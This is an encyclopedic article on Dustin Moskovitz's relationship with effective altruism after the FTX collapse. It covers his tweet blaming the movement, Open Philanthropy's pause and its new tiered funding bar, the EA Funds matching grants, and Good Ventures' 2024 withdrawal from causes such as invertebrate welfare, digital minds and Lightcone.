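# Dustin Moskovitz and effective altruism after the FTX collapse

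## Moskovitz's ties to effective altruism and his response to the FTX collapse

Dustin Moskovitz is an American technology entrepreneur who co-founded Facebook and later the workplace-software company Asana. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the largest donors to the causes of effective altruism (EA), a movement that aims to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with given resources. For most of 2022, the movement had a second very rich backer, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed that November, leading to bankruptcy and fraud charges. The money Bankman-Fried had promised to good causes mostly disappeared, and EA became associated with him. Within days of the collapse, Moskovitz said the movement's ideas might be partly to blame. He has since continued to fund most of its priorities, but has dropped some causes and pulled back from parts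 of the community.

### The movement and its largest donors

EA grew out of work by Oxford philosophers, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Its followers compare ways of doing good much as an investor compares returns. A typical question is what it costs to save one life, or to add one year of healthy life, through a given kind of work (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022, *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*). Followers also believe that all lives count equally, wherever people live and even if they will be born generations from now.

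That last idea leads to longtermist giving, which aims to improve the long-run future. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, lists threats that such giving tries to prevent, including pathogens that do not exist yet, nuclear war, asteroid strikes and artificial intelligence that turns on people. At Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker in 2022, the longtermist causes were AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the EA community itself. These causes attract a lot of attention, but the grantmaker always funded others too. On 24 January 2023 Moskovitz tweeted that the funding was "still mostly focused on global health", in a post preserved by the recommendation site Upcarta.

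In *A Letter From Our Founders*, Moskovitz and Tuna say they met on a blind date, found that they both wanted to give away most of their money, and founded a philanthropy called Good Ventures in 2011. Tuna, then a Wall Street Journal reporter, led the work and interviewed hundreds of people. Most of them told the couple to follow their passions, which didn't help much because the couple wanted to get the largest effect for their money. Then Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, told them that iodine deficiency is a leading cause of intellectual disability and that adding iodine to salt prevents it cheaply. They wondered how many other problems had such cheap solutions, and the project that grew out of that question became Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures has since given away more than $5 billion.

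Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy are easy to confuse, and Kahn calls the latter "Moskovitz's own Open Philanthropy foundation". Moskovitz and his wife put their own money into Good Ventures, which sets spending targets and has the final say on its own grants. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, find projects, put them through an internal review and recommend them, mainly to Good Ventures. Good Ventures then pays for the grants it approves, and the grantees carry out the projects.

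Although Moskovitz had the final say, he wrote in June 2024 that he had "deferred for a really long time" to the grantmakers' judgement. In *Should we Audit Dustin Moskovitz* (2022), a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Devin Kalish wrote that Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, had arguably done more than Moskovitz to decide where Moskovitz's money went. But Moskovitz did help make some decisions. In a forum comment from around early 2023, he said there were a few that "the 4 of us (including Cari)" had always made together, one of which seems to have been how much to spend on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The other two people were presumably Karnofsky and Alexander Berger, who was then taking over as Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive.

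Moskovitz also has a vote on Open Philanthropy's board, though not a controlling one. He wrote in 2024 that his apparent power came from the lack of other funders and that he would happily leave the board. He may well be right about the formal structure, but that matters less to grantees, because Open Philanthropy, as an adviser with one very large client, can't recommend much that he won't pay for.

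These ties were all public before FTX collapsed. Kruppa (2020), in *Dustin Moskovitz, the philanthropist conquering Silicon Valley*, described him in the Financial Times as a practitioner of effective altruism whose grants ranged from criminal justice reform to cash transfers for poor families.

### Bankman-Fried and the FTX Future Fund

Bankman-Fried, by contrast, told journalists that he had gone into finance and then moved into cryptocurrency only to "earn to give". Some in EA recommend this approach, which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the pay. Estimates put his fortune at about $24 billion by early 2022, while Kahn gives a figure of $6.8 billion for Moskovitz in November 2022. Both men had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of one's wealth.

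Sam Bankman-Fried funded long-term causes mainly through the FTX Future Fund, which his FTX Foundation launched in February 2022. The fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly up to $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million. Some of that went to science, including $10 million for a startup working on a universal COVID-19 vaccine. A good deal went back into the effective altruism movement, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes EA worldwide, and $15 million to Longview, which listed MacAskill and the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, as advisers. Beckstead told the Associated Press in May that about five people worked at the foundation, and called it "a bit shoestring."

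FTX collapsed in nine days. On 2 November, according to the *Timeline of FTX collapse*, the news site CoinDesk published details of a balance sheet that relied heavily on FTT, a token FTX had issued. On 6 November the head of the rival exchange Binance announced that he would sell his FTT, and the next day FTX's customers made more withdrawals than on any previous day. FTX could not pay them all. According to *Sadly, FTX* (2022), a reconstruction that a blogger published on 17 November, this was because about $10 billion of customers' money had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, which had lost heavily on risky bets. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

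The Future Fund's staff had resigned the night before. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues, including MacAskill, the fund's unpaid adviser, wrote on the EA Forum that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business behind the fund. They expected that the fund would probably fail to honour many grants it had already committed. That left Open Philanthropy as the main funder of the same causes. It paused most new longtermist grants and later raised its funding bar, the minimum value for money it requires of a grant.

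### The tweet, and MacAskill's statement

Moskovitz's best-known remark on the FTX collapse is a tweet that both news reports quoted on 14 November 2022. He wrote that EA had either "encouraged Sam's unethical behavior, or provided a convenient rationalization for such actions", and added, "Either is bad."

The tweet could be making either of two different accusations. The first is that EA's ideas helped produce the conduct, because someone who sincerely believes that more money means more lives saved may come to think it is worth gambling other people's deposits. The second is that Bankman-Fried would have done it for his own reasons, and EA gave him a respectable way to justify it to himself and everyone else.

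Moskovitz's tweet also leaves out the possibility that EA played no part in Bankman-Fried's conduct. One person who had worked at Alameda in its first months, and left on bad terms, came close to that view in the comments under the Future Fund team's resignation. This former colleague did not think Bankman-Fried's character flaws came from EA, and suspected that he wanted power and saw doing good as a way to get it, but warned that this guess deserved hardly any weight. But the same person recalled "an inclination to see the ends as justifying the means". And if good works were a route to power, the movement was useful to him as cover, which is hard to distinguish from the rationalization in the second half of Moskovitz's tweet. The rationalization charge looks easier to support than the encouragement charge. Only Bankman-Fried could settle whether EA encouraged him, and he has not been a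 reliable witness.

MacAskill's public statement seems at first to say the opposite. He posted it on Twitter on 11 November and copied it to the forum the next day (MacAskill 2022, *A personal statement on FTX*). He wrote that if the people at FTX had deceived others and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community", and that a clear-thinking member should oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning. He pointed to passages against such reasoning in his own *What We Owe the Future* and Ord's *The Precipice*, and to an essay by Karnofsky on the dangers of trying to maximise anything. Kahn took the statement as resistance to the suggestion that the movement shared responsibility.

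MacAskill's thread was probably not a reply to Moskovitz. In a later forum discussion of how core figures in EA had reacted, Moskovitz linked to a Twitter thread of his own as containing "some taking it seriously thoughts", adding, "People debate if I'm core I guess." Judging by Twitter's post ID numbers, he posted that thread about a day after MacAskill's. If the famous tweet was part of it, MacAskill posted first and had other critics in mind.

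The two statements are mostly compatible. MacAskill's claim is about what EA's principles allow, while Moskovitz's is about how the ideas affected one man or how he used them. A person can break a rule and still draw comfort from the doctrine that contains it, and needs a rationalization only if there is a rule to get around. So even if MacAskill is entirely right about the principles, the second half of Moskovitz's tweet could still be true.

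Moskovitz wrote in his statement that some of the goodwill FTX enjoyed had come from its association with ideas he had spent his career promoting, and that he was ashamed if that goodwill "laundered fraud". At the end, he wrote that he had known people inside and outside the community worried about harmful misuse of EA ideas, but had thought the worry speculative and unlikely. "I was probably wrong," he wrote. Kahn quotes the line about goodwill but not the later admission.

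Whether EA encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct remains disputed. MacAskill defends the movement by saying that its books warn against exactly this behaviour. They do, but Kahn points out that the warnings rest partly on the utilitarian argument that the bad publicity from doing harm would hurt the larger cause more than the harm could help it. A reader who feels sure of not getting caught can dismiss that argument. This doesn't show that Bankman-Fried did so, but it makes it harder to treat the warnings as proof that EA could not have encouraged him.

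The first forum reader to respond to MacAskill's *A personal statement on FTX* said it was fair to feel betrayed, but that MacAskill's own role mattered more. The reader asked what checks he had made on FTX before agreeing to advise the fund, and whether he had known of a 2018 dispute over Bankman-Fried's leadership at Alameda. Moskovitz, the movement's other big donor, soon faced similar questions.

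### Audits and the next scandal

On 28 November 2022, Kalish asked on the forum whether the community should have an independent investigator look into Moskovitz's fortune. He stressed that he did not suspect Moskovitz of anything. But Moskovitz was now by far the largest funder, and Kalish asked readers to imagine how stupid everyone would feel if he turned out, five years later, to be "a second SBF". Checking the one remaining big donor seemed to him a more obvious step than arguing over exactly what had gone wrong at FTX.

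Moskovitz replied in the comments by 2 December. He wrote that everyone knew how he had become rich, "in cinematic detail" (the 2010 film *The Social Network* is about Facebook's founding). He said California's tax authority had recently audited his filings for 2016 to 2018, and his team ran a self-audit every year to prepare for real audits. He added that Asana was a public company with outside auditors and had put out a new filing the day before. He was open to a further audit but "generally skeptical it's actually adding that much", and thought it might be more novel to hire someone to dig up dirt on him, as politicians do with themselves.

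One commenter found this very reassuring, and it is reassuring about the source of the money. But a tax audit tests whether a person has declared his income, and would not necessarily catch a company that lends out its customers' deposits. Asana's accounts are better evidence, because the company sells software subscriptions and does not hold its users' savings. FTX's history also partly supports Moskovitz's doubts about audits. According to *Sadly, FTX*, accountants who later came under investigation had audited the company before it collapsed. Another commenter worried that much of EA now depended on one man's net worth, and suggested that perhaps somebody should publish forecasts of it.

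More than a year later, Moskovitz returned to the subject in an essay, *Works in Progress*, which Nathan Young linked to on the forum on 14 February 2024. One reader praised Moskovitz's account of his own ethics, in which utilitarianism is a guiding star but he obeys the law and ordinary moral limits without working out each case afresh. The reader objected that the essay didn't discuss institutions, arguing that FTX was a failure by some individuals to show humility and common-sense virtue, but also "a failure by the community, its infrastructure, and processes" to spot and correct the problem.

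Moskovitz said that if another major donor came along with "a more mysterious financial background than mine", the EA community should "totally pressure them to undergo an audit!" But he doubted that the next scandal would look like FTX. "The real problem to me was the lack of smoking guns," he wrote, because it is very hard to remove someone from power without one. His examples were Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. Moskovitz predicted that "we will again fail to identify and correct possible scandals", and he wasn't sure that people should blame themselves for it as much as they did. He had written the essay partly so that the next failure would not look fatal to EA or any other movement.

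The record of 2018 gives Moskovitz's answer some support. There were warnings, some of them serious, but nothing that would have convicted anyone. Kerry Vaughan, who had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism and later broke with the movement, commented on the resignation post by Beckstead and colleagues that a large group had quit Alameda together after its first six months. He said their complaints included poor controls on moving money and no clear line between investors' money and the firm's. Vaughan believed that this had circulated widely among EA leaders, but he did not allege that any of them knew of a fraud. One former employee called parts of his summary inaccurate and said there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Another, the colleague who had suspected Bankman-Fried of a hunger for power, thought one of Vaughan's points was overstated but basically right, and remembered Bankman-Fried's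 "flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards".

Moskovitz's reply misjudges what institutions are for. He treats the task as removing a powerful person, which does require proof, but nobody in EA could have removed Bankman-Fried from FTX. EA organisations could have declined his money or refused to lend him their good name, and unease about someone's accounts is enough reason to do either. At least one group outside the movement's core did turn down the money. The Future Fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, and Kahn reports that Our World in Data's trustees rejected the grant after due diligence and other checks. The group's director did not say what the checks had found, but the refusal counts against the view that little could be done without proof.

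By June 2024, Moskovitz's attention had shifted from Bankman-Fried's conduct to its effect on his own reputation. In a long forum argument about his grantmaking, another participant suggested that new donors who gave through Open Philanthropy would continue to harm his reputation. Moskovitz replied that this could well be true, but that FTX's existence as a separate foundation hadn't protected him either. He complained that outsiders saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'".

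The coverage from November 2022 partly supports him. Beaty and Gamboa introduce Moskovitz and Tuna immediately after Bankman-Fried, as people who "are also major funders and backers of the movement". Kahn writes, correctly, that Open Philanthropy gave to many of the same causes as Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. Both articles quote Moskovitz's tweet criticising EA, and one takes its headline from it. Although he had criticised the movement in public faster and more bluntly than most people with a stake in it, reporters still treated him as the other EA billionaire.

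## How Open Philanthropy treated the projects that lost FTX money

Open Philanthropy first responded on 10 November 2022, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, in a forum post by Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX or related companies and would honour its existing commitments. However, it was pausing most new longtermist commitments for about a month while it worked out which projects it could still afford.

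### The pause and its causes

The pause covered all three longtermist causes, but staff could still approve urgent grants, particularly small ones, that seemed very likely to pass a stricter test. They would also pay to prevent serious disruption to core grantees' work. People could keep applying, but staff would not assess most applications until the pause ended. Karnofsky expected no immediate change to global health grants because FTX's foundation had concentrated on longtermist causes.

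He already knew that the funding bar would have to rise. If the groups that FTX had funded all turned to Open Philanthropy, the same money would have to cover many more applicants. The donors' own assets had also fallen, partly because Moskovitz still held a lot of stock in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value over 2022. Karnofsky added that Open Philanthropy's rate of spending was rising as the longtermist community grew.

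Some longtermist projects would probably have struggled to get money in 2023 even if FTX had survived. The falling stock market had already led Open Philanthropy to adjust its funding bar for global health in mid-2022. Berger reports that it had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to charities recommended by GiveWell but gave $350 million.

### Rescue or exit grants

Forum readers disagreed about whether Open Philanthropy should make up for the lost FTX money. One commenter under Karnofsky's post thought it should increase its longtermist spending "quite significantly" over the next year or so. Another argued that each new dollar should achieve unusually much, because the people and project ideas were all still there and the Future Fund had already done much of the vetting. This commenter suggested that Open Philanthropy ask the Future Fund's former staff which of their grants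 they were most enthusiastic about and plan to fund those, perhaps after further checks.

A third commenter replied that a grant from FTX did not prove that a project deserved one from Open Philanthropy. Technology stocks were down and a recession seemed likely, so a project that Open Philanthropy funded for a year might never find another funder. The commenter thought it would be better to give people three-month exit grants so that they could move to other work, and that if the weakest fifth of FTX's projects weren't worth funding, they should close. The commenter conceded that founders might hesitate to start new projects without a safety net, and that this argument was easy to make for someone with no FTX money at stake.

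The sceptic was right not to treat the Future Fund's choices as settled, because it had made its grants quickly, with a tiny staff, when money seemed almost unlimited. But its grantees had a claim to help that had little to do with the quality of their projects. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that they "had made decisions based on funding promises that never materialized". An exit grant partly meets that claim, because it helps the person without committing anyone to the project, though three months is not long for someone who has moved country or hired staff.

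### The application form

After the collapse, some university researchers never received the money they had been counting on, while others had received it and were trying to repay it before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Grantees outside the Future Fund also lost money. The investigative newsroom ProPublica had a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, partly for reporting on pandemics, and Fortune (2022) reported that it had received only the first instalment before the charity put the rest on hold.

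Later in November, Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited Future Fund grantees in its longtermist fields to apply through a form if they had not received all the money the fund had promised them, or if they had received it but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors. In the second case, Open Philanthropy would consider paying for the same work again so that the first payment could go back to people who had lost money. It had not yet decided whether returning the money was right, and was unsure whether the law would allow it.

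Open Philanthropy judged applicants who had lost FTX money by its usual standard of whether their work was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them, but promised to consider the benefits of stability and continuity, which gave them a small advantage over newcomers.

One reader asked whether Open Philanthropy would also guarantee grantees against clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's managers demand the return of money it has already paid out. A staff member said they did not expect to offer this. Another commenter explained that such a guarantee might backfire, because having Open Philanthropy's money behind them would make grantees more attractive to sue. The commenter compared this to a graduate student who negligently breaks someone's leg, and who is hardly worth suing unless insured. FTX's managers later recovered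 about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court.

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 through this programme to help individual grantees with career transitions, which is close to what the advocate of exit grants had wanted. That figure excludes grants to organisations, which appear on separate pages. One of these grants gave the University of Maryland $350,000 over three years for Tom Goldstein's research on how neural networks generalise. Open Philanthropy says on that grant's page that the application came through the call for FTX grantees.

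Other cases are less clear. Lionel Levine at Cornell and the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, had both been Future Fund grantees. Open Philanthropy recommended $342,645 for Levine's work on AI safety and $170,000 for the legal group, but neither grant description mentions FTX. Either project might have received the money even if FTX had not collapsed. The two grants that are clearly part of the programme add up to about $1.1 million, which must be well short of its total spending.

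### The new funding bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year. On 30 January 2023, in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky explained how it had set the new bar. Team leaders ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, and he merged their lists into one. The ranking also included some grants by FTX-linked funders. Staff ranked one grant above another if Open Philanthropy would choose it when it could make only one of the two. If the first million dollars of a grant seemed much more useful than the second, they could rank the two parts separately.

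Staff then divided the list into tiers, with the best grants in tier 1, and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with a yearly budget. Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in tiers 1 to 4, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate. By value, about 40% of its own longtermist grantmaking over those 18 months would have been in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. Karnofsky considered 55% a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still have qualified.

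Open Philanthropy set the budget by asking how much it could spend each year if its longtermist capital had to run out in 20 to 50 years. If capital K earns a return r after inflation and has to last n years, the constant yearly spending is K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). If K were $1 billion and r were 5%, spending about $80 million a year would exhaust the money in 20 years, and spending about $55 million would exhaust it in 50. The two figures are fairly close because the capital earns $50 million in its first year, so the 20-year plan reduces it by only $30 million that year and the 50-year plan by $5 million.

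In practice the new bar was more cautious than either figure. Karnofsky wrote that spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up the capital in about 20 years. On the hypothetical $1 billion, that would mean starting at around $40 million a year, less than the capital earns, so the fund would grow at first. He expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the money over the next few years and wanted to be able to fund them.

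Some readers thought this was far too slow. One argued that if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, it made no sense to set up a 50-year stream of alignment funding. Open Philanthropy replied that it might want extra capital for a "crunch time" when the dangers were clearer, and that even a 10–25% chance of a later arrival was some reason to hold money back. It also said that it had looked down the ranked list and did not think the grants below the bar were good enough to justify spending faster. This last point matters most, because even if AI will arrive soon, spending immediately makes sense only if there are good grants to make.

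Outsiders could not check that judgement because Open Philanthropy did not publish the ranking. A commenter who worked with Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, wrote that the uncertainty made the organisation more hesitant to launch projects that would need longtermist money. Others feared that people would read a published list as a ranking of organisations, even though the tiers applied to particular grants. Several grantees offered to have their own tiers made public.

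Open Philanthropy had helped the charity Effective Ventures buy Wytham Abbey, a building near Oxford, for conferences and retreats. The proposal arrived while FTX was promising huge sums, and Berger writes that it would not have met the new bar afterwards. Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell the building. Berger did not think falling below the new bar made the purchase a mistake in itself, since funders who regret no grants after expected funding halves "weren't spending aggressively enough before." He did regret failing to foresee how the building would look to the public.

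### Matching donations to smaller funds

Many of the smallest projects depended on two other sources of money, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Both belong to EA Funds, which pools donations and specialises in grants of less than $300,000. Neither fund was fully independent of Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money and 84% of the EA Infrastructure Fund's, according to Linch (2023), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund. Two Open Philanthropy employees also chaired the funds, and their supervisor at Open Philanthropy sat on the board of the charity that housed the funds.

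In August 2023, EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving it fixed grants and would instead match other donors' gifts for six months, adding $2 for each $1, up to $3.5 million per fund. Both chairs would step down. Claire Zabel, the supervisor, wrote that the aim was to make the funds less dependent on Open Philanthropy's opinion of them. She added that the matching money would probably have gone to other longtermist grants otherwise.

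The Long-Term Future Fund wanted to give away $1 million a month and expected about $120,000 a month from the public. Open Philanthropy's match would add $240,000, leaving the fund $640,000 a month short of what it needed for projects it thought worth funding. A public appeal then helped a good deal, and by 13 September Linch no longer considered either fund very short of money for the coming six months. The match for the Long-Term Future Fund had run out by 21 December, while donors to the EA Infrastructure Fund had drawn only $1.3 million of the $3.5 million available.

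Good Ventures lists $3.15 million for EA Funds in February 2023, before the match began, $3.37 million in May, and a little over $5 million in December, most of which was probably the match. That makes about $11.5 million for the year. In 2022 the two funds paid out $25 million between them, and if Linch's percentages apply to those payments, Open Philanthropy's share was nearly $16 million. So its support for these small projects seems to have fallen in the year after FTX collapsed, when they needed it most.

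### How much of the gap Open Philanthropy filled

Open Philanthropy's grant totals make its response to the loss of FTX money look larger than it was. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $400 million in grants in 2021 and over $650 million in 2022. In 2023 it recommended over $750 million. But these totals include malaria nets, vaccine research, farm animal welfare and much else that FTX had hardly funded. Only about 30% of Open Philanthropy's funding through 2022 had gone to longtermist causes.

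A reader of Karnofsky's January post went through Open Philanthropy's public grants database and counted 142 longtermist grants since July 2021, worth about $235 million. That is nearly $160 million a year over 18 months, about what the Future Fund had awarded between February and September 2022. Open Philanthropy would have had to at least double its longtermist spending immediately to replace the Future Fund completely, but Berger wrote in March 2024 that its grants against catastrophic risks, as it now called the longtermist causes, had not "increased much yet".

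Most of the gap therefore stayed open in 2023. Total spending was flat, but the recipients may have changed. If only about 55% of Open Philanthropy's earlier spending would have passed the new bar, the rest became available for better projects, including some that FTX had abandoned. In that case, the weakest projects of both funders shared the loss. This division was defensible, although some groups lost Open Philanthropy funding because FTX, a company they had never dealt with, had failed.

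Berger explains that Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to grant tens of billions of dollars eventually, so the collapse more than halved its forecast of the money available for catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic, which means that halving the total doubles the good done by the next dollar. It therefore decided to aim to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, if it could find enough projects above the new bar. Staffing was one obstacle, because its grantmaking in this area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while the number of staff working on it had only doubled. Berger thought it had hired too slowly.

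By the end of 2024, Good Ventures had less room to pay for further growth. Berger (2025) writes in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that fitted its founders' plan to give their money away, and that Open Philanthropy was turning more towards other donors. Moskovitz and Tuna had also decided that year to stop funding some causes.

### Moskovitz's part in these decisions

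Karnofsky announced the pause, merged the rankings and sent the new guidance to grantmakers. Nothing in the public record suggests that Moskovitz chose which of the projects that lost FTX money to save, or placed any grant in a tier. His influence was on the size of the budget. The fall in his wealth was one reason for the higher bar, and he said he had always helped decide how much went to existential risks. The later review of how to divide money between global health and catastrophic risks also ended in a recommendation to him and Tuna.

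By March 2024, Moskovitz was already becoming more involved in individual grants. Berger wrote that month that Tuna in particular had become more engaged and that Moskovitz had been thinking more about philanthropy. Berger warned that some decisions staff would recently have made on their own would now reflect the couple's input.

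## Why Moskovitz stopped funding some causes in 2024

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new ones in the near term. The cuts were less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. No whole programme closed, and Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving in the remaining areas. Oliver Habryka, a critic of the decision, later estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, which would put the cuts at less than $30 million a year.

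Good Ventures said that it had expanded quickly and that working across so many areas had "stretched us too thin". It had not planned for the time and energy each new cause took from its leaders. Good Ventures relies on a separate organisation to find its grants and, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, has no staff of its own, so these leaders were presumably Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that the cuts were no judgement on the grantees' work. It also admitted that it was very likely passing up significant chances to do good.

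Berger (2024) shared the news on the EA Forum on 14 June, in *An update from Good Ventures*, and apologised to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise. He warned that his staff would now need a stronger case for any grant that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. He also called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, and said Open Philanthropy would expand its work advising other donors sooner than planned.

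### Which causes lost their funding

Neither organisation published a list of the causes it dropped. Berger named only digital minds, research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, which his staff had hoped to enter. All other details come from commenters and grantees. One commenter listed wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), digital minds and gene editing. Another said the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, with money from the dropped work moving to other work in that field.

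That November, grantees confirmed most of the animal causes on the list in replies to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (Tremlett, 2024). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides equipment to stun shrimp before slaughter, had relied on Open Philanthropy for 80–90% of its money. Its grant ran until the end of 2025, which gave it about 18 months to find a replacement. The Navigation Fund, another philanthropic funder, agreed to fill the gap through 2026. The same fund covered Wild Animal Initiative and Rethink Priorities' work on insects. Scientists studying insect sentience had replaced only some of their lost money. Other donors stepped in, as Good Ventures had hoped, but the largest replacement funding came from one fund and lasted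 only a year or two.

Parts of the rationalist community, which centres on the website LessWrong and overlaps with EA, also lost funding. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which operates LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley called Lighthaven. He understood from an email that Open Philanthropy could no longer recommend grants to Lightcone, although Lightcone works on AI safety. In a November 2024 appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Lightcone needed about $3 million for the next year and had about $200,000 in the bank. He said most of its past funders could no longer support it, for reasons "mostly orthogonal to cost-effectiveness".

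Habryka also believed many other groups and researchers had become ineligible, but he labelled his list of them speculation. The director of Leaf, which works with high-school students, reported a separate rule against community-building grants for minors.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz answered critics at length in the comments under Berger's post. One of them asked why research on digital minds should take more of his attention than technical AI safety, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a euphemism for not believing in the work. Moskovitz replied that he spent some energy on nearly every cause, and that this was harder when he lacked conviction. He put up with anxiety about retribution for his national political work because he believed in that work. But after thinking about insect welfare for a long time, he still wasn't convinced that money was better spent on insects than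 on chickens, cows or pigs. He wanted someone who felt strongly about the cause to "take the wheel".

The charge that limited attention was a euphemism for low conviction is about half right. Moskovitz said openly that low conviction was one of his reasons, though he also wrote that he generally believed the areas he was leaving were valuable in expectation. But his attention really was limited. Although none of the small areas cost much, he found that they kept multiplying, and each came with people to deal with and decisions to defend.

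Moskovitz also felt responsible for what his money supported. He wanted "agency over our grants" and did not want to see someone he loathed being given a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform". He accepted that he might be giving up some good, and preferred that to feeling answerable for people he could not vouch for. A strict utilitarian would consider only whether the grant did more good than the alternatives.

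The last reason was a lack of trust. Moskovitz had first tried to "take a scalpel to the problem" by removing individual grants, but he couldn't tell at the time of a grant whether he would later regret it, and he couldn't get to know every grantee himself. He had disagreed with the results too often to trust the community by default, and added, "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either." This reason best explains why he dropped whole areas. If neither he nor his advisers could reliably spot the troublesome grants in advance, the only way to avoid them was to stop funding the kinds of work that produced them. Good Ventures left this reason out of its announcement, perhaps because it would have embarrassed the partner it still relied on.

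### How the FTX collapse contributed

Moskovitz had long wanted more large donors. When FTX appeared, he wrote, "it felt like plurality was happening", and after it collapsed he became "quite fixated" on the subject again. One commenter thought it had been a mistake to treat two big funders as enough. Moskovitz replied that he had never thought two were enough, but had seen FTX's arrival as "momentum", and that he no longer expected more donors to arrive soon.

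He also recalled a time when "the capital felt ~infinite" and the funders assumed everything else was infinite too. He didn't say when this was, but it sounds much more like early 2022 than the period after the collapse.

Being the only large donor again made his other complaints worse. A group that lost its Good Ventures grant often had no comparable funder to apply to, so declining to fund it could look like choosing to close it. Moskovitz complained that people blamed him "even for the things we don't do". Still, the FTX collapse can't be the whole explanation. The cuts came 19 months later, and most of his objections were to particular kinds of work, which he might have come to dislike even if another billionaire had been funding the field.

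### Habryka's case against the cuts

Habryka mainly objected that Good Ventures had not really narrowed its priorities. AI safety was still a priority, he argued, so if the aim was only to do fewer things, groups working on it should still have been able to compete on their results. He thought the policy amounted to "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same goals as Moskovitz. He gave the example of research on digital minds, because whether AI systems have morally important interests could affect how people should try to control them.

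Moskovitz conceded much of this. He wrote that Good Ventures was "reducing surface area" and that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to drop enough of the areas causing trouble. He had taken one of Habryka's comments as an accusation of lying. Habryka said he had not meant that, but thought the announcement should have been clearer about the blacklist side of the policy.

Moskovitz also objected to the rationalists' norm of decoupling, which means judging an idea apart from the reputation or other views of the person who holds it. He thought it had become "a kind of purity test" that brought in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something unusual. He said that rationalists who wanted "carte blanche" should find funders who believed in that way of working. Habryka replied that he wanted Open Philanthropy to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, not to give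 it carte blanche. He argued that a donor could fund useful work in a community without belonging to it or liking its norms.

Near the end of this exchange Moskovitz wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm. He was referring to the rationalists, not effective altruism as a whole. He had just written that the rationalist community did not need to be "inextricably linked" to everything else that Open Philanthropy and EA did.

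Habryka also argued that the unusual projects had paid for themselves by attracting other donors. He said early work on subjects such as wild animal suffering and mind uploading had helped draw in Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who had all made fortunes in technology. Another commenter similarly argued that campaigns for better treatment of chickens had existed before EA money arrived, but newer ideas such as stunning shrimp before slaughter had found funding only because EA funders were willing to consider strange proposals.

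Moskovitz found it hard to believe that these donors would have stayed away otherwise. He had watched the movement become less attractive to other funders as it grew, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. He also said Habryka could treat the episode as evidence of how people he wanted to persuade reacted to his ideas. Habryka agreed that he should change his mind somewhat.

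Neither Moskovitz nor Habryka offered much evidence about what had influenced any particular donor. The Navigation Fund's support for shrimp and insect welfare strengthens Habryka's case a little, since it shows that unusual causes can attract other funding. But the fund filled these gaps only after Good Ventures withdrew, which is what Moskovitz had hoped would happen.

Habryka's complaint about donor diversification was more personal. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants, which he described as attempts to make it easier for new donors to give. He said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund their development and discouraged him from working on them. During his last application, he said, it took six months and then told him it would not fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong, without having asked for his plans or a budget.

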